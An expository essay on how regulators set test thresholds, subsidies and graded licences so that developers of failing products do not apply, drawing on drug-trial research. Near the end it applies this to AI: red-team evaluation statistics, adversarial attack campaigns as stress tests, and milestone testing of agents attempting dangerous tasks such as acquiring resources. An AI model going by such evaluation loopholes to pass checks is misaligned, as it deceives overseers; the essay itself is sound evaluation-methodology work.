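The critical threshold guarantees that no failing product is submitted, but only if developers know how good their products are. In practice, many can only guess. An unsure developer will apply if its chance of passing, averaged over the possibilities that its product is sound or failing, is at least C/R.

The $10 million trial from earlier has a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, and approval is worth $100 million. C/R is 10%, which is higher than the false-pass rate, so the test deters a developer that knows its drug is failing. But a developer that thinks its drug has a 1 in 15 chance of being sound can still expect to break even. If 1,500 such developers apply, 100 of the drugs will be sound and 1,400 failing. The regulator can expect to approve 80 of the sound drugs and 70 of the failing ones, so almost half of the drugs it approves will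 not work.

This is the worst case, in which every applicant is as doubtful as it can be while still finding the trial worthwhile. Shi, Bates and Wainwright prove in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* that the regulator cannot guarantee a lower share of failing products without knowing more about its applicants. A regulator may therefore need a threshold stricter than C/R. Tetenov kept C/R as the cautious choice for unsure developers by assuming that a regulator's losses depend on how bad the product is, so a barely failing one does little damage. Shi and her co-authors count every failing product as equally harmful, which suits a regulator that has to meet a fixed standard.

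*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that drug trials should use a threshold of roughly C/4R, which is 2.5% in the example, and that the threshold should differ between drugs. At this level, at most a quarter of approved drugs can be failing, whatever developers believe when they apply. That would suit a regulator that thinks approving a failing drug does three times as much harm as approving a sound one does good. But more sound drugs will fail the test or never be submitted, so the advice never to go below the critical threshold holds only to the extent that developers know whether their drugs are sound.

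### Risk-averse developers

A small company that puts most of its money into one trial may go bankrupt if the trial fails, so it will want better odds than expected profit alone would require. Shi and her co-authors model this by assuming that the richer a company is, the less each extra dollar matters to it. They set the value of wealth w at w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is 0 for a company that cares only about expected profit and 0.7 for a highly risk-averse one.

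Suppose a trial costs $200 million and approval is worth $1 billion. A company that cares only about expected profit will apply if its chance of passing is above 20%. Under the formula with γ at 0.7, a company with $5 billion needs a chance of about 21%, almost the same. A company with $250 million needs about 42%, because a failure would leave it with only $50 million.

Risk aversion therefore makes bluffing less attractive, so a regulator dealing with risk-averse developers can use a looser threshold. If it ignores risk aversion, it will lose sound products, particularly from small companies. In this example, testing a sound drug with a 35% chance of passing would be worthwhile for the large company but not for the small one. But the regulator cannot simply set the threshold to suit small companies, because large ones could use it too.

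Shi and her co-authors apply their results to the three simplified FDA protocols described earlier, assuming that the trial costs $200 million and the company has $5 billion. They calculate the highest possible share of failing drugs among those approved:

| Protocol and value of approving a sound drug | No risk aversion | High risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Modernized, $1 billion | 2% | 1.9% |
| Modernized, $25 billion | 38.8% | 22.9% |
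| Accelerated, $1 billion | 20% | 18.8% |
| Accelerated, $25 billion | 88.6% | 78.3% |

Risk aversion makes little difference at $1 billion and much more at $25 billion, because a very large payoff is worth less to a risk-averse company than its dollar value. Even so, the accelerated protocol remains inadequate for the most lucrative drugs. Shi and her co-authors suggest that the FDA might loosen its threshold for less lucrative drugs. They also assume that a failing drug earns at most $800 million, however much a sound one would earn. The results in the table would therefore be worse for products whose buyers cannot tell failing ones from sound ones.

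### Weighing the harm to patients

None of this accounts for how ill the patients are. Someone with an untreatable cancer may lose little by trying an ineffective drug but a great deal if the regulator refuses an effective one. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates thresholds that reflect this difference.

They first estimate how much each kind of mistake harms patients' health. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and refusing an effective one leaves them with the disease. They estimate the severity of each disease from 2010 US data, and also count the harm to trial participants who receive ineffective treatment. They then assign a probability that the drug works, and find the trial size and threshold that together minimize expected harm. A more common disease justifies a larger trial because the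 decision affects more patients.

Their thresholds, which are the rates at which an ineffective drug would pass, range widely around the conventional 2.5%:

| Disease | Threshold with the lowest expected harm |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) presents a later version of the analysis. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to heart failure devices.

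The calculation treats the chance that a drug works as fixed, but a looser threshold would change which drugs companies submit. A 27.9% false-pass rate deters companies from testing useless drugs in a $50 million trial only if approval is worth less than about $180 million. If approval were worth $1 billion, a company could expect to make $229 million by testing a useless drug for pancreatic cancer. Suppose this led companies to submit 20 useless drugs for each sound one. Even if every sound drug passed, about 85% of approved drugs would be useless, and patients with little time left would have no good way to choose among them.

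The 1.2% threshold for prostate cancer has the opposite problem. If a $50 million trial leads to a $1 billion market, the critical threshold is 5%, so the stricter 1.2% threshold protects patients from failing drugs that informed developers would not have submitted anyway. A regulator could combine the two approaches by starting from the critical threshold and adjusting it for the harm to patients. If the disease is deadly enough to justify a looser rule, the regulator should repeat the harm calculation with the larger number of failing drugs it expects developers to submit.

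The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials gives the agency more room to set standards case by case. These trials combine their results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a drug works. Companies usually adjust the standard for such a trial until an ineffective drug would rarely meet it, and critics say this makes the standard too strict. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the draft lets a company skip the adjustment in specific contexts if the agency agrees and the company justifies the design in other ways. An ineffective drug could still pass a trial designed this way, and its developer can estimate the chance of that happening. The regulator needs the same estimate to know whether a developer would profit from seeking approval for a drug it believes is ineffective.

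### Paying for tests in small markets

As a market shrinks, C/R rises and so does the critical threshold. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $12 million, the critical threshold is 83%. In theory, the regulator could approve almost every drug and rely on the cost of the trial to keep failing ones away. But the regulator would learn very little from the trial, and any developer that was honestly mistaken about its drug would probably get it approved. If the trial costs more than approval is worth, no threshold will help, because a developer would lose money even if approval were certain.

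A government can instead keep the threshold strict and pay part of the cost of the trial. It can pay in advance, as a grant, or afterwards and only if the product wins approval, as a refund. Suppose the test has a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, and the government covers 55% of the $10 million cost. The developer's expected profit is:

| | No subsidy | 55% refund on approval | 55% grant in advance |
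|---|---|---|---|
| Sound product | −$0.4 million | +$4 million | +$5.1 million |
| Failing product | −$9.4 million | −$9.1 million | −$3.9 million |

Without a subsidy, the sound product stays off the market. The refund raises the value of approval from $12 million to $17.5 million, which is enough to bring it in. The developer of a failing product has only a 5% chance of collecting the refund, so it has almost as much reason to stay away as before. The grant also brings in the sound product, but it cuts the loss from bluffing by more than half.

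The grant still deters bluffing in this small market, though it would not do so in a larger one. If approval were worth $100 million, a developer with a failing product would expect to lose $5 million without a subsidy and $4.7 million with the refund, but with the grant it would expect to gain $500,000. A government that does not know how valuable each market is therefore takes a bigger risk with grants. If s is the share of the cost that it covers, the highest false-pass rate that still deters bluffing is:

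- with a refund, C / (R + sC)
- with a grant, (1 − s)C / R

As s approaches 100%, the limit for a grant falls to zero, because a developer that loses nothing by testing will test any product. The limit for a refund falls only to C/(R + C), which is 45% in the small market.

A refund need not cost the government more than a grant. In the small market, the sound product would just break even with a grant of $400,000 or a refund of $500,000. The government would pay the refund 80% of the time, so the refund's expected cost is also $400,000. A 55% subsidy is far more than this example needs, but real developers will want some profit, and risk-averse ones will want much more. A refund also does not help a company that cannot raise the initial $10 million. The company may be able to borrow against the refund, but a lender would have to judge whether the product was sound.

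Refunds work less well when the test often misses dangerous products. If a dangerous product has a 74% chance of passing because its side effect is rare, its developer would expect to lose $1.1 million without a subsidy but to gain about $3 million with the 55% refund. A regulator should therefore make sure that safety tests are likely to find the harm before subsidising them.

### A simulated refund for antibiotics

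*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies refunds for antibiotics. Companies have little reason to develop these drugs because patients take them for a short time, prices have to stay low, and doctors limit their use to prevent resistance. Antibiotics fell from 13% of the drugs the FDA approved in 1980 to 4% in the 2000s.

In their proposal, a developer can run up to four trials, each with at most 200 patients. After each trial, the regulator adds the new results to the earlier ones and approves the drug if the combined evidence is strong enough. The method keeps the overall false-pass rate at or below 5% however many trials the developer runs. The developer can stop at any point, and if it wins approval, the regulator refunds a fixed share of its trial costs. Neither side knows at the start whether the drug works.

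The simulated antibiotic cures 65% of patients, compared with a baseline of 50%. Approval is worth $240 million to the developer and $2 billion to society, and each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. The best refund is only 10.8% of the cost. It raises the benefit to society by about 5.5% compared with the same series of trials without a refund, and makes the developer about 22% less likely to give up.

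The larger gain comes from splitting the testing into stages, because a developer that can start small and stop early risks less money on a drug it is unsure about. Artola Velasco and her co-authors also simulate a rule that allows only one trial, with up to 800 patients. Their proposal beats this rule by more than 35% even when the single trial has the best possible refund, and by 50% to 60% without a refund.

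The best refund is usually the smallest one that changes what the developer does. Small increases often don't change its behaviour, so the government pays more for the same trials. But at certain levels the developer switches to a different plan, such as continuing after a disappointing result, and the benefit to society jumps. This is clearest when testing is more expensive. With a fixed cost of $100 million per trial and $100,000 per patient, a 200-patient trial costs half of what approval is worth, and the developer won't start unless the refund reaches 55.1%. That is also the best refund, however much society values the drug, because paying more would achieve nothing else.

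The results vary a lot with the assumptions. If approval is worth $5 billion to the developer, the best refund is zero. If the developer is slightly pessimistic about its drug, the best refund is about 40%, and if it is optimistic, none is needed. With another method of measuring the evidence that is better at detecting drugs only slightly above the baseline, the gain over a single trial is at most 15%. If the government misjudges the costs or the developer's reward by 5%, the refund can roughly double or fall to almost nothing, but the benefit to society falls by less than 1%.

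The simulation was not designed to test whether refunds attract bluffers. The simulated developers do not know whether their drugs work, and every approval is counted as worth $2 billion to society, even if the drug does not work. For the expensive trials, where the refund is largest, bluffing would lose money. A developer that knew its drug did not work would have to spend at least $100 million to enter. Even if it ran all four trials at full size, its approval and refund together would be worth about $500 million, and a 5% chance of that is worth only $25 million.

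## Offering graded approval and a choice of tests

Because the critical threshold differs between products, a regulator that uses one threshold for all of them will be too loose with the most profitable and too strict with the least profitable. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* compares a market worth five times the cost of the trial with one worth fifty times. The trial is a noisy one, in which a sound drug shifts the expected result by only one standard error:

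| | Approval worth 5 times the trial cost | Approval worth 50 times the trial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from bluffing against a 5% test | −75% of the trial cost | +150% of the trial cost |
| Highest false-pass rate that deters bluffing | 20% | 2% |
| Sound drugs that pass a 5% test | 26% | 26% |
| Sound drugs that pass at the highest deterring rate | 56% | 15% |

In the smaller market, moving from 5% to 20% would more than double the share of sound drugs that pass, without attracting any failing ones. In the larger market, moving from 5% to 2% would keep failing drugs out but also reject many sound ones. Bates and colleagues consider a severe disease and a milder one. For the severe disease, approving a sound drug does ten times as much good as approving a failing one does harm. For the milder disease, the good is only four-sevenths of the harm. With these values, the 2% test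 is better for the severe disease only if more than about 96% of the available drugs are failing, and for the milder disease if more than about 57% are.

A regulator could set a separate threshold for each market, but it would have to know what each market is worth. Bates and colleagues instead propose limiting what the developer can earn.

### Licences that depend on the evidence

A graded licence is an approval whose scope or permitted profit rises with the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues study a version that limits profit. Before paying for the trial, the developer chooses a licence from the regulator's list. Each licence states the most that the developer may earn after each possible result.

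Suppose a $10 million trial can give a weak, promising or strong result, and the regulator offers three licences:

| Result | Chance for a failing product | Chance for a sound product | Graded licence | $100 million licence | $1 billion licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Promising | 9% | 40% | $50 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Strong | 1% | 40% | $550 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

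Under the graded licence, a failing product has a 9% chance of earning $50 million and a 1% chance of earning $550 million. That averages $10 million, the cost of the trial, so the developer has no reason to apply. The other two licences also average $10 million for a failing product.

Bates and colleagues prove that a list of licences is incentive-aligned exactly when every licence on it, divided by the cost of the test, is an e-value. The proof is short:

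1. The developer of a failing product can expect to earn the average value of its licence, minus the cost of the test, C.
2. It therefore expects no profit exactly when the average value of the licence is at most C.
3. Dividing by C, this is the same as requiring that the licence divided by C has an average of at most 1.
4. A licence cannot be negative. The licence divided by C is therefore a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the product is failing, which is the definition of an e-value.

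The steps also work in reverse, so multiplying any e-value by C gives a licence that deters bluffing. The graded licence in the example corresponds to e-values of 0, 5 and 55. The condition must hold for every kind of failing product. If the market is worth less than the licence allows, bluffing is even less attractive.

The C/R rule is a special case. A developer that passes an ordinary test earns R, so its e-value is R/C if it passes and zero if it fails. For a product that should fail, the average e-value is the false-pass rate times R/C, which is at most 1 when the false-pass rate is at most C/R.

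### Why the regulator should offer every such licence

Tetenov's argument for caution also applies to graded licences. A list containing only e-value licences does no harm even if every available product is failing. If even one licence makes bluffing profitable, the harm grows with the number of failing products while the benefit from the sound ones stays the same, so with enough failing products the harm will exceed the benefit. A regulator that does not know the mix of sound and failing products can therefore guard against the worst case only with an incentive-aligned list.

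Bates and colleagues recommend the longest of these lists, which includes every e-value licence. Adding an e-value licence cannot attract failing products, but it may suit a developer of a sound product who would otherwise not have applied. The complete list therefore attracts the largest number of sound products. It is also the best list for the public if the benefit of a sound product rises in proportion to its developer's profit. That assumption is reasonable when higher profits come from treating more patients, but not when they come from higher prices.

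The complete list is infinitely long, but the regulator does not have to write it out. The developer can propose a licence, and the regulator only has to check that the licence's average value for a failing product is at most C.

A developer with a sound product will choose the licence that pays best in its own market. For the three licences above, its expected profit is:

| | Market worth $100 million | Market worth $1 billion |
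|---|---|---|
| Graded licence | $50 million | $230 million |
| $100 million licence | $70 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion licence | $30 million | $390 million |

In both markets the developer's best choice is an all-or-nothing licence, which works like an ordinary test. The false-pass rate is 10% in the smaller market and 1% in the larger one, equal to C/R in both. The developer chooses the right threshold for its market without the regulator needing to know the market's value.

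The reason is that the e-value condition works like a budget. Each dollar promised for a strong result uses up one cent of the $10 million, because a failing product gets that result 1% of the time. A dollar promised for a promising result uses up nine cents. A sound product is equally likely to get either result, so its developer puts as much as it can on the strong one. It spends what is left on the promising one only when the licence for a strong result covers its whole market. With a finely graded trial result, this always leads to a single cut-off. Bates and colleagues derive this result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about which tests have the most power.

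A risk-averse developer might still choose the graded licence in the larger market, because it pays something 80% of the time instead of 40%. Developers who can run the trial in stages may also prefer an alternative to a single all-or-nothing bet.

The profit limit need not cost the developer of a sound product much, because e-values tend to grow exponentially with trial size. If a drug improves outcomes by a fifth of a standard deviation, a suitable licence would typically be worth about 55 times the cost of the trial after 200 participants and about 3,000 times after 400.

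### A choice of tests for unsure developers

When developers are unsure whether their products are sound, the regulator would like to give the more confident ones an easier test. It cannot just ask how confident they are, because they would all claim to be confident to get the easier test. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how the regulator can get honest answers by letting developers choose among several tests with different terms.

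If a developer thinks its product has a probability q of being failing, its expected profit from a test with threshold t is:

R × [q × t + (1 − q) × power at t] − C

Up to a point, loosening the threshold raises a sound product's chance of passing more than an unsound one's. Within that range, an easier test is worth more to developers who are confident in their product, so the regulator can charge a price for it that only they will pay.

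One of the paper's examples uses a 2% threshold for products that are 70% likely to be failing and an 18% threshold for those that are 50% likely to be. These are about the loosest thresholds that keep failing products to a quarter of those approved. A sound product passes the 2% test 15% of the time and the 18% test 53% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the regulator could charge $5 million for the stricter test and $30 million for the easier one:

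| Developer's belief about its product | 2% test for $5 million | 18% test for $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely to be failing | gains $3.3 million | gains $5.7 million |
| 70% likely to be failing | gains $0.8 million | loses $1.4 million |
| Certain to be failing | loses $3 million | loses $12 million |

Each developer chooses the test that the regulator would have given it, and a developer that knows its product is failing does not apply. The regulator does not need to know how many developers of each kind there are. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA could raise the price by asking for a down payment or more trials. A down payment is simpler, because more trials would also change the chance of passing.

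The prices work only if the regulator knows what approval is worth. If it were worth $200 million, the more doubtful developer would gain $27 million from the easier test and only $7 million from the stricter one, so it would choose the easier test, and 44% of the products approved from developers like it would be failing. If approval were worth $50 million, even the more confident developer would take neither test. With the complete list of e-value licences, the regulator does not need to know what approval is worth.

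The regulator can also make a test only so easy and still sell it this way. In the example, loosening the threshold beyond 31% helps a failing product more than a sound one, so confident developers are no longer willing to pay the most. To sell an easier test, the regulator would have to control the reward as well as the price, and markets usually set the reward for drugs.

The regulator must also know how likely sound products are to pass. Shi and colleagues find that too many unsound products get through when sound products are less effective than the regulator assumed. In their example, the error is negligible when sound products are more effective than assumed. They therefore advise designing the tests around the weakest plausible effect.

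### Asking developers how well the product works

A regulator may also want developers to say how large an effect they expect. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) studies how to reward honest answers when the regulator does not know how much results vary between patients. This variation is a nuisance parameter because it affects the evidence but not whether the product is sound.

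A common e-value is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the result would be if the developer's claim were true than if the product did nothing. Ramdas shows that basing a licence on this ratio encourages developers to exaggerate. For example, a product might improve outcomes by one unit, with a standard deviation of one unit, and be tested in a trial with a single observation. A developer that claims the true effect of one unit can expect a licence worth 2.7 times the trial cost, while one that claims two units can expect 7.4 times.

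Developers can also gain by understating the variance. Suppose a developer claims an effect of one unit and a variance of 1, but the product does nothing and the variance is really 2. The average licence is then worth 1.65 times the trial cost, so bluffing with a $10 million trial brings an expected profit of $6.5 million. To prevent this, every licence must deter bluffing at every possible variance, not only the one the developer claims.

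Ramdas constructs licences that do this and also reward honesty. One kind pays most when the result is close to the developer's claim and least when the result is close to zero. With one choice of settings, the developer of the one-unit product gains 7.8% of the trial cost by claiming one unit, 5.7% by claiming one and a half, and nothing by claiming two. A truthful claim earns the most whatever the variation, so the developer does not need to know the variation either.

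These gains are small because the licence always pays between 50% and 150% of the trial cost, so Ramdas adds a second payment that grows with the evidence but does not depend on the claim. The honesty result assumes that the developer can earn everything its licence allows, which will not be true if the licence allows more than the developer could earn in the market.

Rewarding honesty can conflict with offering the most generous licences. In one of Ramdas's examples, the regulator could make each licence pay more after some results without making bluffing profitable. But every developer of a sound product would then prefer to make the largest claim it can.

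### Partial approval and fear of criticism

Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, gives a different reason for grading approval. In this model, the public eventually learns how good the product was and criticises the regulator for any mistake. The regulator has no reliable estimate of the odds, so it tries to minimise its largest possible mistake.

Suppose a product could be anything from 10 units worse than the existing one to 30 units better, and the regulator has no useful evidence. Full approval risks a loss of up to 10, and refusal risks forgoing a gain of up to 30. If the regulator approves the product for 75% of the market, it risks losing at most 7.5, whether the product turns out to be worse or better.

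Evidence helps the regulator, but developers in the model can hide their failures. In Malladi's main example, a company testing self-driving cars can leave out trips that went wrong but cannot invent successful ones. If a car completes 90% of its trips without an error and each trip costs $9, a successful trip costs $10 on average. A worse car that succeeds half the time at $5 a trip also costs $10 per success. If approval is worth the same to the companies testing these two cars, they will submit the same evidence, and the regulator cannot tell the cars apart.

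Any single pass mark will therefore let in some bad cars that are cheap to test and keep out some good ones that are expensive to test. Malladi shows that the regulator can reduce its largest mistake by approving a car in more districts as the company reports more successful trips. Delaying approval can have a similar effect. Malladi quotes a former FDA scientist who was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months. The scientist's supervisor refused because, if anything went wrong, people would say they had rushed it.

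If critics also blame the regulator for the cost of testing, its best rule gives some approval to developers that submit no evidence. Developers that want more approval then need less evidence to set themselves apart. But this rule is not incentive-aligned, because a developer that spends nothing on tests can only gain from a failing product.

The case for partial approval also depends on what the regulator wants. Malladi proves that an ordinary cut-off is just as good for a regulator that can estimate the odds and wants the best average outcome. For a cautious regulator that nobody blames for missed approvals, a cut-off is best. The model is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why regulators delay than as a justification for delay.

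### What regulators can limit instead of profit

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA does not cap profits. But regulators can limit how many people use a product, what they use it for, where, and for how long. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) proposes letting companies sell a limited amount of a drug while its trials are running, with the limit changing as evidence accumulates. His slides for the National Academies describe a licence to sell no more than a set quantity over a set period.

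Others have proposed limiting who may use a drug. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive licensing US style* reports an FDA plan to approve drugs for "limited" use in serious conditions based on smaller, shorter studies. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, recommend letting regulators restrict early access to particular patient groups. *Adaptive licensing* (2012) describes the wider idea as replacing a single yes-or-no decision with repeated rounds of data gathering and review.

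To turn a profit limit into a limit on users, the regulator must know the profit per user. If it estimates that a company earns $10,000 per patient, it will let a $50 million licence cover 5,000 patients. If the company actually earns $20,000 per patient, the licence is worth $100 million, twice what the regulator intended. Bluffing with the graded licence from the earlier example would then return $20 million on average for a $10 million trial.

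The same thing happens if the developer can widen its access. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has not approved, and buyers may resell a product to people outside the permitted group. If a developer can earn up to k times what its licence is meant to allow, the regulator has to divide every limit by k to be sure of deterring bluffing. This also reduces what developers of sound products can earn. A regulator that limits users therefore still has to estimate profits, a task the complete list of profit licences was meant to avoid.

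The regulator also has to know the cost of the test, because the licence is a multiple of that cost. A developer that reports spending $20 million on a $10 million trial gets a licence twice as large as it should. Xu and colleagues study a regulator that does not know the cost. In the simpler version of their model, the regulator does best by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that sets how much of the market the company may serve during the trial and what result it needs for final approval. They estimate that such policies could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to society. But the model assumes that the company and the regulator have the same beliefs about how well the drug works, so it does not test whether the offer attracts bluffers.

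Sales during the trial make bluffing more attractive, because the developer keeps the profit even if the product fails. If the developer earns a profit of S before the result arrives, the highest false-pass rate that deters bluffing falls from C/R to (C − S)/R. For a $50 million trial (C) and a $1 billion market (R), early profits of $30 million would lower that rate from 5% to 2%. If early profits exceeded the cost of the trial, no threshold would deter bluffing. Manski leaves open how partial approval would affect which drugs companies develop.

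Healthcare Economist, a blog, objects that a regulator would find it hard to justify limiting sales of a beneficial drug or allowing any sales of a harmful one. A limit can still make sense because the regulator does not yet know whether the drug is beneficial or harmful, but the limit may be hard to defend to patients who want the drug. Healthcare Economist also doubts that insurers would pay before full approval. If they did not, the licence would be worth less to developers of both sound and failing products.

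For rare harms, even a clean trial may justify only a small licence. A 3,000-person trial has a 74% chance of missing the one-in-10,000 side effect described earlier, so a licence granted for a clean result can be worth at most 1.35 times the cost of the trial. With 30,000 participants, the limit rises to about 20 times the trial's cost. If dangerous and safe products always gave the same results, no licence could attract developers of safe products while deterring developers of dangerous ones.

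A profit limit also does not limit harm directly, whereas a limit on the number of users does when the users are the ones injured. If a single user can injure many other people, the regulator may also have to restrict how the product is used.

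## Writing a safety requirement that a test can enforce

Thresholds, prices and licences can screen products only if safe and unsafe products tend to produce different test results. That depends partly on what the regulator requires a product to show. Some safety requirements can be checked only with an enormous test, and others have loopholes that a stricter threshold will not close.

### Showing that a harm is rare

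Suppose a product must seriously injure fewer than one user in 10,000. If its true rate of serious injury is p, the chance that none of n trial participants is seriously injured is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a trial with no serious injuries, the regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* it works for samples of more than 30.

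Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 participants. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, its harm rate on such prompts could still be as high as one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough to lower the bound to one in 701.

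Extra prompts cost much less than extra patients, but many are variations on the same template and tend to get similar answers. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. By a standard approximation, 30,000 such prompts provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly one in 2,900.

The rule of three sets the false-pass rate for a product exactly at the limit, but a sound product also needs a reasonable chance of passing. Allowing one injury helps, though the trial must then be larger to keep the same false-pass rate:

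| True injury rate | Chance of passing with 30,000 people and no injuries allowed | Chance of passing with 47,400 people and one injury allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (failing) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% |

A product twice as safe as the rule requires would fail the smaller trial almost four times in five, and its developer may not even apply. An earlier example assumed a cost of $100,000 per participant. At that rate, 30,000 participants would cost $3 billion, five times the value of approval in that example.

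Vaccine makers have run trials of this size. In 1999, the maker of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, withdrew it after studies linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, at a rate of about one extra case per 10,000 infants. The trials before approval had not shown the link. Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine at the time and needed to rule out the same problem. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck employees, describes a four-year trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, whereas new vaccines usually go through trials of 5,000 to 10,000 people.

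Because some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, Merck gave half the infants in its trial a placebo. The trial would stop early if the vaccinated group had significantly more cases than the placebo group. To pass, the vaccine also needed final data that ruled out more than a tenfold increase in risk. This requirement was stricter than it sounds, because Merck expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, and with that many, the vaccine would pass only if no more than four were in the vaccinated group. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, while trials of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk stopped early 85% to 91% of the time.

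Merck's vaccine and a competitor each passed a trial of more than 60,000 infants. Later studies in the United States and several other countries still found about one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. The trials were large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, but not one this small.

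### Testing for something more common

A regulator can use a smaller trial if the injury has a warning sign that is more common than the injury. Drugs that cause fatal liver failure usually do so in at most one patient in 10,000, so most trials include no cases. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) advises companies to look for patients whose blood tests show both damaged liver cells and a build-up of bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes, when nothing but the drug explains the results. Such patients are about ten times as common as patients with liver failure. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a 3,000-person trial has a 95% chance of including at least one patient with the warning sign.

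This proxy also makes bluffing much less attractive. If the regulator refused any drug with a warning case, the false-pass rate would fall from 74% to 5%. A $50 million trial would then deter bluffing for any reward up to $1 billion, instead of the $67 million calculated earlier.

In practice, the FDA treats one case as worrying and two as strong evidence of danger. It did not approve dilevalol, a beta-blocker with two cases in about 1,000 patients, and a study in Portugal later revealed fatal liver injury. After one case with tasosartan, the FDA asked for data on many more patients. The developer abandoned the drug, so nobody found out how often it would have caused liver failure.

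A rule based on signs of liver-cell damage alone would keep many sound drugs off the market. Such signs are easier to find, but they appear in up to half of patients taking tacrine, which does not cause liver failure.

Drug regulators use a proxy for torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm disorder that can kill. The disorder is too rare to detect in trials of most of the drugs that cause it, so regulators look at whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat. Under a guideline that the FDA adopted in 2005, companies ran studies designed to rule out an increase of 10 milliseconds. They also screen compounds in the laboratory for a related effect on heart cells. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* reports that this screening has practically eliminated the risk of approving a drug that causes the disorder. But the screening also flags drugs that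 pose no such risk, and companies have dropped some of them during development.

Another option is a stress test, which puts a product in conditions where a dangerous one is likely to fail. Kaur imagines expert attackers who can get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous AI models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the regulator approves models that withstand one attack campaign, the false-pass rate is 10% and the power is 90%. Requiring models to withstand two independent campaigns lowers the false-pass rate to 1% and the power to 81%. By Kaur's calculation, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts for a harm rate of one in 1,000.

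More powerful attackers do not necessarily make a better test, because they may also succeed against acceptable models. If they succeed against 85% of acceptable models, only 15% will survive one campaign, and almost none will survive five. The regulator needs to know how often the attackers succeed against dangerous models and against acceptable ones, which means trying them on models whose status is already known. Even then, the test shows how a model behaves under attack and provides little evidence about how often it causes harm in ordinary use.

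When a harm requires several steps, a developer can test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing all four, so testing the milestones takes far fewer runs than waiting for a complete success.

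Suppose the agent fails ten tests at each of the four milestones. If every failure in real use sends it back to the beginning, these 40 tests show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same tests support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume, without testing it, that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. If one hidden factor determined success at every milestone, the agent could be as likely to complete the whole task as to pass a single milestone.

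A developer can also offer a safety case, a structured argument that combines test results with other evidence that a harm is unlikely. A safety case can cover harms that are too rare or too dangerous to test directly. But a regulator can't easily estimate how often the developer of a failing product could produce a convincing one, so it has no false-pass rate to compare with C/R. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could prove and rejecting any safety case whose conclusion requires more than the total, but is unsure whether this would work for safety cases that rely partly on qualitative evidence.

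### When two failing products make a passing one

A limit on a single injury rate is expensive to check, but a developer cannot get around it by mixing products. If two products each injure more than one user in 10,000, giving every customer one or the other at random will also injure more than one in 10,000. Developers can get around some other requirements by mixing products, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows why that makes those requirements harder to enforce.

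They start from an ideal that they call the perfect market outcome: every developer of a failing product stays out, and every developer of a sound one enters. As in the licensing schemes described earlier, the developer pays a fee and chooses a licence that limits its earnings according to the test result. Singh and colleagues describe each product by its evidence distribution, which gives the probability of every possible result. They prove that some list of licences achieves the ideal if and only if every random mixture of failing evidence distributions also counts as failing. (The set of failing distributions must also include its boundary, so a product exactly at the limit fails.)

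A rule might require an AI model to be more than 60% accurate for each of two groups of users. Model A is 90% accurate for the first group and 50% for the second, and Model B is the reverse. Both models fail, but a service that picks one of them at random for each question is 70% accurate for both groups, so it meets the requirement.

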